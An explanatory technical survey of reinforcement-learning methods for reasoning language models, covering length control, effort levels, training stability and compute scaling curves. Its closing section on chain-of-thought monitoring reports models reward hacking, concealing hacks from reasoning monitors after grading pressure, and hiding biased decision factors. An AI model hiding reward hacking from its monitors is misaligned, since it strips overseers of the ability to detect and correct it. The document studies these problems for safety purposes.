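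Controlling length is harder on tasks without a single right answer. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two models on open-ended prompts with a reward model. When GR³ shortened responses by about a third, the models kept only 70% and 76% of the quality gained from training without length control. Graded scores within a group are often close, so even a modest length factor can turn a positive advantage negative. On one set of saved rollouts, GR³ reversed the sign of 11.7% of the advantages, but only 0.3% when the researchers converted the same scores to pass or fail.

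Their alternative calculates the advantage from quality alone and then adds a bonus:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i.$$

The term $h_i$ is above zero only if response $i$ has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average positive-advantage response. The weight $\lambda_g$ is larger when the positive-advantage responses are close in quality. Length can therefore strengthen a positive update but never reverse an update's direction. At a similar reduction in length, the models kept 98% and 102% of the quality gain. These results favour the researchers' own method, and they conflict with the chat results for GR³, where shorter responses scored no worse. But the sign reversals are a good reason not to assume that a penalty tuned on mathematics will work with a reward model.

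### Matching the budget to the request or the problem

A user may want a quick answer to one question and a thorough answer to the next. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow a length stated in the prompt, such as "Think for 2,000 tokens." If $n^*$ is the requested length and $n$ the actual one, the first version of the reward is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n^* - n|,$$

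where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.0003$, a correct answer loses 0.3 for being 1,000 tokens too long or too short. The second version treats the request as a maximum:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n^* - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big).$$

A correct answer now gets a reward of 0.5 if it uses the whole budget, 0.8 if it finishes 1,000 tokens early and 0.2 if it runs 1,000 tokens over. Because the reward falls gradually, the model can still learn from answers that exceed the limit.

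During training, the requested lengths ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens. The average response length came within about 3% of the request on mathematics tests and within 20 to 40% on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Individual responses could miss by more, since long and short ones cancel out in the average. The exact-length version was about one percentage point less accurate than the same model trained without length targets, while the maximum-length version matched that model's accuracy. The South Korean company Naver used both rewards to train a larger model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained it for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward and 100 with the maximum-length reward, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

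Requested lengths depend on the user knowing how hard the problem is. Adaptive penalties estimate this from the rollouts. The method of Xiang and colleagues can be written as

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta\,\ell\,\max(p,\ 1/G),$$

where $p$ is the share of the $G$ rollouts that are correct and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. With 16 rollouts, each token costs 16 times as much on a problem the model always solves as on one it solves once. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way for 100 steps halved its token use with little loss of accuracy. The model spent 21% of its tokens on the easiest half of the test problems, whereas L1's exact-length version spent 50%. The second figure is unsurprising for a model told to write the same amount every time.

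*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) combines this idea with DAPO's buffer. For correct answers, it multiplies the penalty near the maximum length by $s^\gamma$, where $s$ is the share of rollouts that solved the problem and $\gamma$ is a constant, so correct answers to hard problems can run longer. The right penalty strength can also change as the model improves, so *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues) adjusts the penalty during training instead of fixing it in advance.

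Developers can also control length without any training. In forced interruption, the program stops the reasoning when the budget runs out and prompts the model for an answer. To make the model reason for longer, the program can add the word "Wait" when the model tries to finish. Aggarwal and Welleck applied this method, known as S1, to the model they had trained L1 from. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1, partly because S1 often cut the reasoning off in the middle of a step. Interruption still guarantees a limit, so it's a useful backup for a model already trained to control its reasoning length.

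### How labs train effort settings

Most users choose a named effort level instead of a number of tokens. DeepSeek-V4 has three: Non-think, High and Max. The specialist for each level had its own length penalty and context window (the most text the model can handle at once) during reinforcement learning. Max had the weaker penalty and longer window of the two reasoning modes. It also adds an instruction to the prompt that demands thorough work and forbids shortcuts. *DeepSeek-V4* gives these scores for the larger model:

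| Test | Non-think | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| MCPAtlas (tool use) | 69.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

Turning reasoning on helps a great deal in mathematics and modestly in software. Going from High to Max helps mainly on the hardest problems. The first three rows also reflect different context limits, since DeepSeek allowed 8,000 tokens for Non-think, 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max.

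DeepSeek has since replaced the separate modes with a single scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes putting an effort number from 1 to 100 in the prompt during reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes several responses at each of a few effort levels, and the program compares responses only with others at the same level. Comparing short low-effort answers with long high-effort ones would give the model less incentive to treat the levels differently. The length penalty is strongest at the lowest level and weakens as the number rises. The model can also follow numbers between those used in training. In DeepSeek's public service, "high" means 75 and "low" means 50.

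The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar combination of an effort number and a penalty proportional to length. At an effort of 512, the highest it reports, the model solved 35% of the problems in DeepSWE, a software test, when training was 79% complete, and 41% at the end. Training also raised the level at which extra effort stopped helping. Response lengths varied by less than 5% within each phase of the second half of the run, so these gains came more from better use of tokens than from longer responses.

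Closed labs say much less about what their settings do. Raschka notes that in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, the Ultra setting uses about as much effort as Max but speeds up the work with four subagents, or helper copies of the model. A higher setting may therefore mean more parallel work instead of a longer chain of thought. Setting names also differ between companies. In its comparison with closed models, DeepSeek ran Claude Opus 4.6 at "Max", GPT-5.4 at "xHigh" and Gemini 3.1 Pro at "High", but there is no common scale to show whether those settings were equivalent.

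*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested reasoning-effort settings on eight models and four benchmarks. Higher effort often solved more tasks but failed some that lower effort had solved. On simple tasks that every level solved, higher effort cost much more with no benefit. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money when models worked as agents. The study calls reasoning effort a "credence good", something buyers can't judge even after paying for it. It recommends that providers specify the token budget and behaviour behind each level. Until they do, customers can find the right level only by testing on their own tasks.

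### Signs that length control has gone wrong

A rising share of truncated responses is an early warning, because the checker normally marks a response wrong if it reaches the maximum length before giving an answer, even if the reasoning was sound. When *DAPO* left truncated responses out of the update, AIME accuracy rose from 30% to 36%. But if these responses never count, training doesn't discourage the model from running past the limit. *Apriel-Reasoner* therefore always applies the full penalty to truncated responses, even on hard problems. Nohara and colleagues reduced truncation by choosing a limit that fewer than 10% of responses exceeded when training began.

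Truncation can also distort test scores. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, a report from the Indian company Gnani.AI, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe a generative reward model they trained as a judge. Its JudgeBench score fell from 88.3 to 83.7 when they limited its responses to 4,096 tokens, because some ended before reaching a verdict.

A more serious failure is for the model to stop reasoning altogether. Gnani.AI saw this in an experimental model that it didn't release. The judge scored the model's answers but never saw its reasoning, so the length of the reasoning drifted, and the team tried three ways to control it:

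- A bonus for the shortest reasoning in the group drove the average from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores improved.
- A target with penalties on both sides cut reasoning by 60% and cost more than 25 points on AIME.
- A penalty that applied only above a generous budget preserved the judge's scores without pulling the model towards a set length, and the team adopted it.

Raj and colleagues conclude that if a reward includes a bonus for pushing an easily changed property to an extreme, the model will learn to do so. Length is a clear example, because writing less is much easier to learn than solving harder problems. The judge's scores did not reveal the damage, probably because the answers it scored needed less reasoning than AIME problems do. Halving the tokens did far less damage in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, where the reward still depended on solving mathematics problems.

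A length penalty can appear to work early in training but later cause the model to stop reasoning. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small recommendation model that writes search queries after a short chain of thought. Ordinary GRPO raised query quality from 65.5% to 73.2% and lengthened the typical chain from 52 to 62 tokens. With an added length penalty on good and bad answers alike, quality at first reached 72.8% with only 6 tokens of reasoning. As training continued, the share of responses with any written reasoning fell to 0.2%, and quality dropped to 64.8%, below where it had started.

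The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that such collapses are often abrupt and come early in training. It describes one remedy, GRPO-λ, which applies the length penalty only to the problems in each batch that the model answers correctly most often, so training favors shorter responses to a problem only once the model solves it reliably.

Limiting the penalty to correct answers is not always enough. Li, Lou and colleagues tested a reward of that kind:

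$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \mu}{s}\right)\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 41.3%, about the same as with ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87.2% to 60.5%. Dividing by $s$ may explain why the easier test suffered. If the correct answers to an easy problem differ by only 50 tokens, the formula treats that gap like a gap of thousands on a hard one, so the pressure to shorten never lets up. A lab that checked only its hardest benchmark would have missed the damage.

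The way a cluster handles interruptions can also make responses shorter, even without a length penalty. Large clusters often interrupt rollouts to free processors for other jobs or because a machine fails. Restarting them from the beginning favors short responses, which are more likely to finish before the next interruption. Suppose each 1,000 tokens carries a 10% chance of interruption, and the model would naturally write 1,000 tokens half the time and 10,000 the other half. A short response finishes 90% of the time and a long one only 35%, so about 72% of the completed rollouts will be short. DeepSeek avoids this by saving each token as the model produces it and resuming from where it stopped. Repeating the rollout with the same random choices would also remove the bias, if the software reproduced them exactly, but the model would have to regenerate the lost text.

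## Keeping long runs stable and predicting their results

Settings that work for a few hundred updates can ruin a run of several thousand because small errors build up. By the time accuracy falls, the lab may have used tens of thousands of GPU-hours. Researchers have traced some of these failures to the way large runs divide work between machines. They can also now use the first part of a run to estimate how much the rest is likely to improve accuracy.

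### Generating and training at the same time

In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, a cluster generates a batch of rollouts, updates the model, and then generates the next batch. Many processors sit idle while the last few long responses finish. Asynchronous training avoids this wait by splitting the cluster into generators, which produce rollouts continuously, and trainers, which update the model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 64 of their 80 GPUs for generation and 16 for training.

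The model changes while the generators are writing, so the trainers receive rollouts from a slightly older version of it. The lag is the number of updates the trainers have made since that version. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of handling it. In the older method, the generators write a large batch with a single version of the model, and the trainers make eight updates from it. In PipelineRL, which Mistral used for its Magistral models, the trainers send out new parameters after every update, which the generators switch to in the middle of a response, continuing it with the newer model. To save time, the generators keep the old model's stored calculations for the earlier tokens.

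PipelineRL needed much less compute to reach about the same final accuracy because its processors spent less time idle and its rollouts were fresher. The trainers pause if they get too far ahead of rollout generation. Limits of four and eight updates worked equally well, and Khatri and colleagues chose eight.

### Why the same token gets two probabilities

Generators and trainers can compute different probabilities for the same token even when they hold identical parameters. Generator software is built to write tokens quickly and trainer software to calculate updates, so they use different kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic. These kernels may add the same numbers in a different order, which can slightly change the total because computers round as they go.

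The probability ratio that PPO and GRPO rely on then combines two effects:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}^{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{lag}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

Suppose the generator gives a rare token a probability of 0.0090, while the trainer gives it 0.0100 with the same parameters. Later updates raise the trainer's probability to 0.0110. This is an increase of only 10%, but GRPO divides the new probability by the generator's 0.0090 and gets a ratio of 1.22. The rounding difference has pushed the ratio past the usual limit of 1.2, so GRPO stops reinforcing the token.

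Researchers disagree about how such errors make a run fail. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Ryabinin (2026) blames drift, a persistent bias that accumulates with every training step, and cancels it by adding a term to the update. In tests on models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters under quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save time and memory, the correction matched or beat methods that reweight tokens by the ratio. Its advantage grew as the mismatch got worse.

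Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, emphasise fluctuation instead. They report that lag changes the ratio smoothly, so multiplying each token's update by the unclipped ratio corrects for it, but the mismatch fluctuates, and the same weighting doesn't remove its effects. They aligned the kernels until both programs gave every sampled token exactly the same probability. Training then stayed stable for 20,000 updates, and a model learning to use tools could improve from rollouts 64 updates old. Each training step took less than half as long as in synchronous training with the same kernels.

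On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Shen and colleagues matched the training and generation programs bit for bit and lost 8.7% of generation speed. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes kernels that DeepSeek designed to give identical results in both. Ryabinin considers exact agreement impractical because it would slow generation too much, but that now looks too pessimistic, at least for some models. Where matching kernels exist, removing the mismatch seems safer. A correction like Ryabinin's makes more sense for a lab that wants to save compute with low-precision rollouts.

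### Entropy collapse and other warning signs

A model can also fail by losing its variety. Entropy measures how widely it spreads probability over the possible next tokens $v$:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log \pi_\theta(v).$$

The entropy is 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 when one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy, because making rewarded responses more likely makes all the others less likely. In entropy collapse, entropy falls so far that the rollouts for a problem become nearly identical, which leaves the model with nothing to learn from and little chance of finding a better method. DAPO's higher upper clipping limit, described earlier, is a common defence.

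Falling entropy does not always mean trouble, since it fell in every run that Khatri and colleagues tracked, including the successful ones. Two of their runs, with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, had almost the same entropy at each step, yet the larger batch gave much better results on outside benchmarks.

The truncation rate was a clearer warning sign. With a batch size of 768, runs typically became unstable once 10 to 15% of responses hit the length limit, and they didn't recover without intervention. Truncated responses also leave less usable data for each update. In the group's stable 8-billion-parameter runs at that batch size, truncation stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. With a batch size of 2,048, a run remained stable with truncation rates close to 7%, probably because plenty of complete responses were left in each batch.

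Several other quantities are cheap to record during a run:

| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | A sharp fall while accuracy stalls | Rollouts have lost their variety |
| Truncated responses | A rising share, especially above 10% | Responses are outgrowing the limit |
| Difference between generator and trainer probabilities for the same parameters | A growing gap | Numerical mismatch |
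| Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward | A rising share | Problems no longer suit the model, or variety has collapsed |
| Accuracy on problems outside the training set | A fall while the reward rises | Reward hacking or overfitting |

### Fitting a curve to a training run

Even a stable run may stop improving long before it ends. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a way to predict this. Most of their experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, which they first fine-tuned on reasoning traces and then trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, tested the model on them every 100 steps with 16 attempts at each, and fitted this curve to the average pass rate:

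$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. The exponent $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

A hypothetical run starts at a pass rate of 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is $0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40$. After 8,000 it is $0.2 + 0.4/1.25 = 0.52$, and after 32,000 it is about 0.58. The first quadrupling of compute adds 12 percentage points and the second adds about 6. With an exponent of 2, the run would reach about 0.58 after only 8,000 GPU-hours, but its ceiling would still be 0.6.

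Predictions depend heavily on the curve's shape. In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. A fit to only the first 50,000 hours of data predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate did level off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem.

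The fits also show why a short comparison can pick the wrong recipe:

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint, GPU-hours | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-billion-parameter run, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Maximum response raised from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

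According to these numbers, after 5,000 GPU-hours the standard run has made 79% of its eventual gain, while the run with the larger batch has made only 21%. A lab that stopped there would choose the smaller batch, although the larger one eventually performs better. The advantage of a larger model appears with less compute. Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the smaller model used.

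### What raised the ceiling and what saved time

Khatri and colleagues first tested one design choice at a time in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the winners into a recipe called ScaleRL. It contains no new algorithm. Apart from forced interruption of overlong reasoning, these are its main parts:

| Choice in ScaleRL | Alternatives | Result in the first tests |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO | DAPO, GSPO | Much higher ceiling than DAPO, marginally better than GSPO |
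| 32-bit precision in the last layer | Lower precision | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| PipelineRL | Eight updates from one large batch | Much faster, with a slightly higher ceiling |
| Averaging over all tokens in a group | Averaging by response or over the whole batch | Highest ceiling of the three |
| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation | The group's standard deviation, or no division | Little difference |
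| Leaving out groups with uniform rewards | Keeping them | Higher ceiling |
| Retiring a problem once its pass rate reaches 90% | Continuing to use every problem | Higher ceiling |

The precision result follows from the mismatch between generators and trainers. *MiniMax-M1* had reported that the two programs disagreed most in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token. Doing that layer's arithmetic in 32-bit precision in both programs reduces the disagreement.

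Khatri and colleagues then ran leave-one-out tests. Each started from the full recipe, changed one choice back to its original setting, and ran for 16,000 GPU-hours. Three identical ScaleRL runs had given ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so the researchers treated differences under 0.02 as noise. Every leave-one-out ceiling fell within that margin, even without the extra precision or CISPO. The runs did differ in speed. Going back from CISPO to DAPO, for example, lowered the exponent from 2.01 to 1.77.

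Better precision raised a weak recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, but a lab shouldn't expect it to add nine points to a good one. The benefits of CISPO and extra precision probably overlap. CISPO keeps every token in the update, so a ratio distorted by rounding does less damage and the extra precision has less to correct. The extra precision still improved results on Scout within the full recipe, which is a reason to keep it.

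Khatri and colleagues conclude that the type of loss (the formula the update optimises), the batch size and the precision can move the ceiling, while normalising the advantages, choosing problems by difficulty and penalising length mainly change how fast a run approaches it. The evidence for this division is mixed, because retiring easy problems, one way of choosing by difficulty, seemed to raise the ceiling in the short tests. The early ceilings are also less certain than the later ones. The fits excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which left little data from a run of 4,000, and the baseline became unstable beyond about 3,500.

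CISPO also needed little tuning. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 on its token weights gave similar results, whereas changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed its performance ceiling. GSPO was also insensitive to its exact clipping limits, but only when they were about ten times as wide as those Alibaba had used. Some GSPO runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not Scout, even though Alibaba developed GSPO to stabilise mixture-of-experts models like Scout.

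### How far the predictions reach

Khatri and colleagues rebuilt the DeepSeek, DAPO, Mistral and MiniMax recipes in their own software, and ScaleRL beat all of these versions. The comparison is therefore better evidence about ScaleRL than about the other labs' systems. Their DAPO lacked the step that refills a batch after dropping uniform groups, though they gave it a larger batch to compensate. Their GRPO run became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO for 10,400 steps. Nearly all the evidence comes from two models and one set of mathematics problems, though a run that mixed mathematics and code followed a separate, predictable curve for each.

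A more basic limit is that the validation problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve predicts success on questions like those in training. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising early while the validation score kept improving. An accurate forecast of the validation score would therefore have been a poor guide to the benchmark scores.

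ScaleRL's largest run is also small by current standards. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) says big runs use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks at a time. His example is Beam, whose reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or roughly seven million GPU-hours. That is 70 times the GPU-hours of ScaleRL's largest run, on newer processors.

Many runs end before any plateau is visible, and in 2026 several groups, including Meta for its Muse Spark model, described their results with a simpler law, called log-linear:

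$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + m\,\log\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute, $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at that amount and $m$ is the slope. Each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. In the invented run above, a line of this form through 0.40 at 2,000 hours and 0.52 at 8,000 gives 0.64 at 32,000, while the saturating curve gives 0.58. The line reaches a perfect score of 1.0 at about two million hours and predicts impossible scores beyond that.

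Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. They trained one version on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Within the first 200 steps, the laws were often almost indistinguishable. After step 200, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to level off, as the saturating curve predicts.

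Predictions of mathematics scores and of the average score held up well to about twice the compute used for the fit. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning benchmarks, whose scores fluctuated more during training. This test is harder than ScaleRL's because it uses benchmarks that differ from the training data. The two studies forecast over fairly similar ranges. Khatri and colleagues also mostly forecast a doubling, from 8,000 to 16,000 hours or from 50,000 to 100,000. Their forecast for Scout extended furthest relative to the fit, nearly tripling the hours from 16,000 to 45,000.

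Cheng and colleagues also suggest why both laws fit. They model a response as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Once execution has stopped improving, accuracy depends on how often the model picks a strategy that works, and both formulas closely approximate the growth of that probability over a limited stretch of training. The error grows with the square of the length of that stretch, but stays below 1% while the probability rises by up to 30 percentage points. The proof assumes a single training problem and makes other strong simplifications, so it can't show where a real run will flatten out. A good fit so far is weak evidence that accuracy won't flatten out later.

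### MiniMax's runs at three trillion parameters

MiniMax's *Forge* (February 2026) describes some of the engineering behind much larger runs. It introduces the company's system for training agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. MiniMax says the design overcomes the usual trade-off between speed, stability and the freedom to train many kinds of agent.

Agent tasks vary greatly in length, which makes their rollouts hard to schedule. If trainers use whichever rollouts finish first, the early training data is mostly short tasks, but if they keep the original order, one slow task holds up everything behind it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how Forge handles this with windowed first-in-first-out scheduling, which lets rollouts overtake one another only within a limited window. Forge also uses prefix-tree merging, which avoids repeating the computation for text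 that several rollouts share.

MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (December 2026) reported training MiniMax M4 with reinforcement learning on 10,000 processors, with a context of a million tokens. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. MiniMax used 20% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the figure for R1-Zero at 3.75%. Twenty per cent is no longer especially high, since Beam used more GPUs for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and for at least as long.

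At this size, some machine is likely to fail during any long run. MiniMax says it built fault tolerance into the training and generation software, the clusters, and the on the order of a million sandboxes (isolated environments where agents run code), so a single failure no longer stops training. The company also spread the work over several families of chips, including Huawei's, because it couldn't get enough of any one kind. Each family needs its own kernels, which makes it harder to keep probabilities consistent.

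MiniMax again used CISPO for the updates. It trained specialist models in 28 domains and then merged them. M4 shows that CISPO can work in a model hundreds of times larger than the one in most of ScaleRL's tests. Without a comparison run at the same scale, it is unclear how much of the result depended on CISPO.

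## Deciding whether to reward the reasoning text

Developers also read the chain of thought, usually with the help of a second model, for signs that the first model is cheating on a task or ignoring its instructions. Scoring the reasoning as part of the reward can make it safer or easier to read. But it can also teach the model to write reasoning that scores well while its behaviour stays the same, and the text then loses its value as evidence.

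### What the reasoning reveals

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this value monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI reports that during training, several frontier models wrote explicitly in their reasoning about what their grader would reward, without any special prompting. The final answers might never have shown this, since a model can give the same answer whether it aims to satisfy the grader or to solve the problem.

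OpenAI's study *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor, the model that does the reading, by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Reasoning text can be a poor guide to how a model decides, even if nobody has tried to shape the text. *Do models say what they learn?* used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model biased rules for approving loans, such as accepting every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide by attributes such as nationality or gender, but its reasoning rarely mentioned them. Checking a nationality takes so little work that the model probably didn't need to write that step down. Some researchers expect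 the text to be more reliable on tasks the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested that idea on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found that monitoring the reasoning could still fail.

### When a grader reads the reasoning

A grader that reads the reasoning and adjusts the reward puts the most direct pressure on the text. Suppose two rollouts for a coding problem take the same forbidden shortcut, but only one mentions it in the reasoning. The grader gives that one 0 and the other 1, so the advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. Both rollouts contain the shortcut, so their effects on its probability roughly cancel. The admission appears only in the rollout with the negative advantage, so it becomes less likely. Process rewards also put direct pressure on the text.

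*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites earlier research in which training against a monitor encouraged models to conceal reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, has since given figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, which suggests that the grader caused the drop.

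If those signs track actual hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80, so anyone who counted only those would have concluded that hacking had fallen by about a tenth.

### Spillover and milder shaping

Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't completely isolate it from the effects of grading. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so an update that makes a statement less likely in answers can also make it less likely in the reasoning. Researchers have observed this spillover, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Redwood thinks the spillover could easily matter more than a small amount of direct grading of the reasoning.

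A model trained with SFT on an older model's outputs may also inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Length penalties depend only on the number of tokens, but they also change what the model writes. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, so a lab that shortens the chain of thought to save money may make its model harder to monitor.

R1's language-consistency reward is milder than a grader because it doesn't depend on what the words say, so the model gains nothing by leaving out an awkward fact. DeepSeek accepted a slight loss in coding scores because people found the text more readable. DeepSeek measured only language consistency and benchmark scores, so its test doesn't show whether the reasoning became a better or worse guide to the model's behaviour.

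### Readable text or untouched text

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the helpfulness reward model scored only R1's final summary, to minimise interference with the reasoning, while the safety reward model also scored the reasoning, to catch harmful content there. Anyone who runs R1 can see its raw reasoning, so DeepSeek had good reason to make that text safe. But the safety reward also put direct pressure on the reasoning, which can teach a model to stop writing something down. DeepSeek limited R1's exposure to this pressure by using these reward models only late in training.

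OpenAI, by contrast, decided not to train o1's reasoning to comply with policies or suit users' preferences. In its 2024 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, it explained that the reasoning had to remain unaltered to be useful for monitoring. It also didn't want users to see unfiltered reasoning, which is one reason it showed them a summary. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues still described monitorability as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

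A summary gives users something readable without changing the original reasoning, but they have to trust that it is accurate. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on summaries, because anyone who downloads a model can read all of its output. Polished reasoning can also make a model seem more reliable than it is, as DeepSeek warned about R1's lively style.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and AISI published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They call monitoring a model's chain of thought imperfect but promising, and warn that the ability to do so may be fragile. They recommend that developers consider how training decisions affect monitorability, which is weaker than a promise never to reward the reasoning text.

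### Training the reasoning to be more informative

A lab could also reward reasoning for revealing more. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes maximising

$$I(O; Z \mid X),$$

the mutual information between the output $O$ and the reasoning $Z$, given the prompt $X$. It measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "approve" or "reject" to a loan request. If the reasoning always makes clear which is coming, the mutual information is one bit. If the reasoning reads the same either way, it is zero.

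This reward needs no monitor and no labels for misbehaviour, so there is no particular monitor for the model to learn to fool. But an overseer wants to know some property $Y$ of the output, such as whether it contains a hack. The paper splits the measure into what the reasoning reveals about $Y$ and what it reveals about the rest of the output once $Y$ is known. Training could raise the total by increasing only the second part. For example, the reasoning might describe a program's layout in more detail and still not mention that the program cheats. The paper's argument for the method assumes that training adds relevant information and never removes any.

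Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested a reward of this kind on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning was undamaged, the reward helped monitors predict unsafe responses. These results show that rewarding the reasoning does not have to make it harder to monitor, but they don't justify adding an ordinary grader and hoping to repair the damage later.

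### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Labs have also graded reasoning by mistake. The largest published share is about 8% of chains of thought, which a technical error exposed to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the case, citing Anthropic's risk report on the model. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also disclosed a case involving Opus 4, which Redwood attributes to miscommunication.

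OpenAI found its own cases after building a system to scan training runs for this problem. According to Redwood's review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. That isn't necessarily less serious than Anthropic's 8%, because exposing the reasoning text to a grader matters only if the text affects the score.

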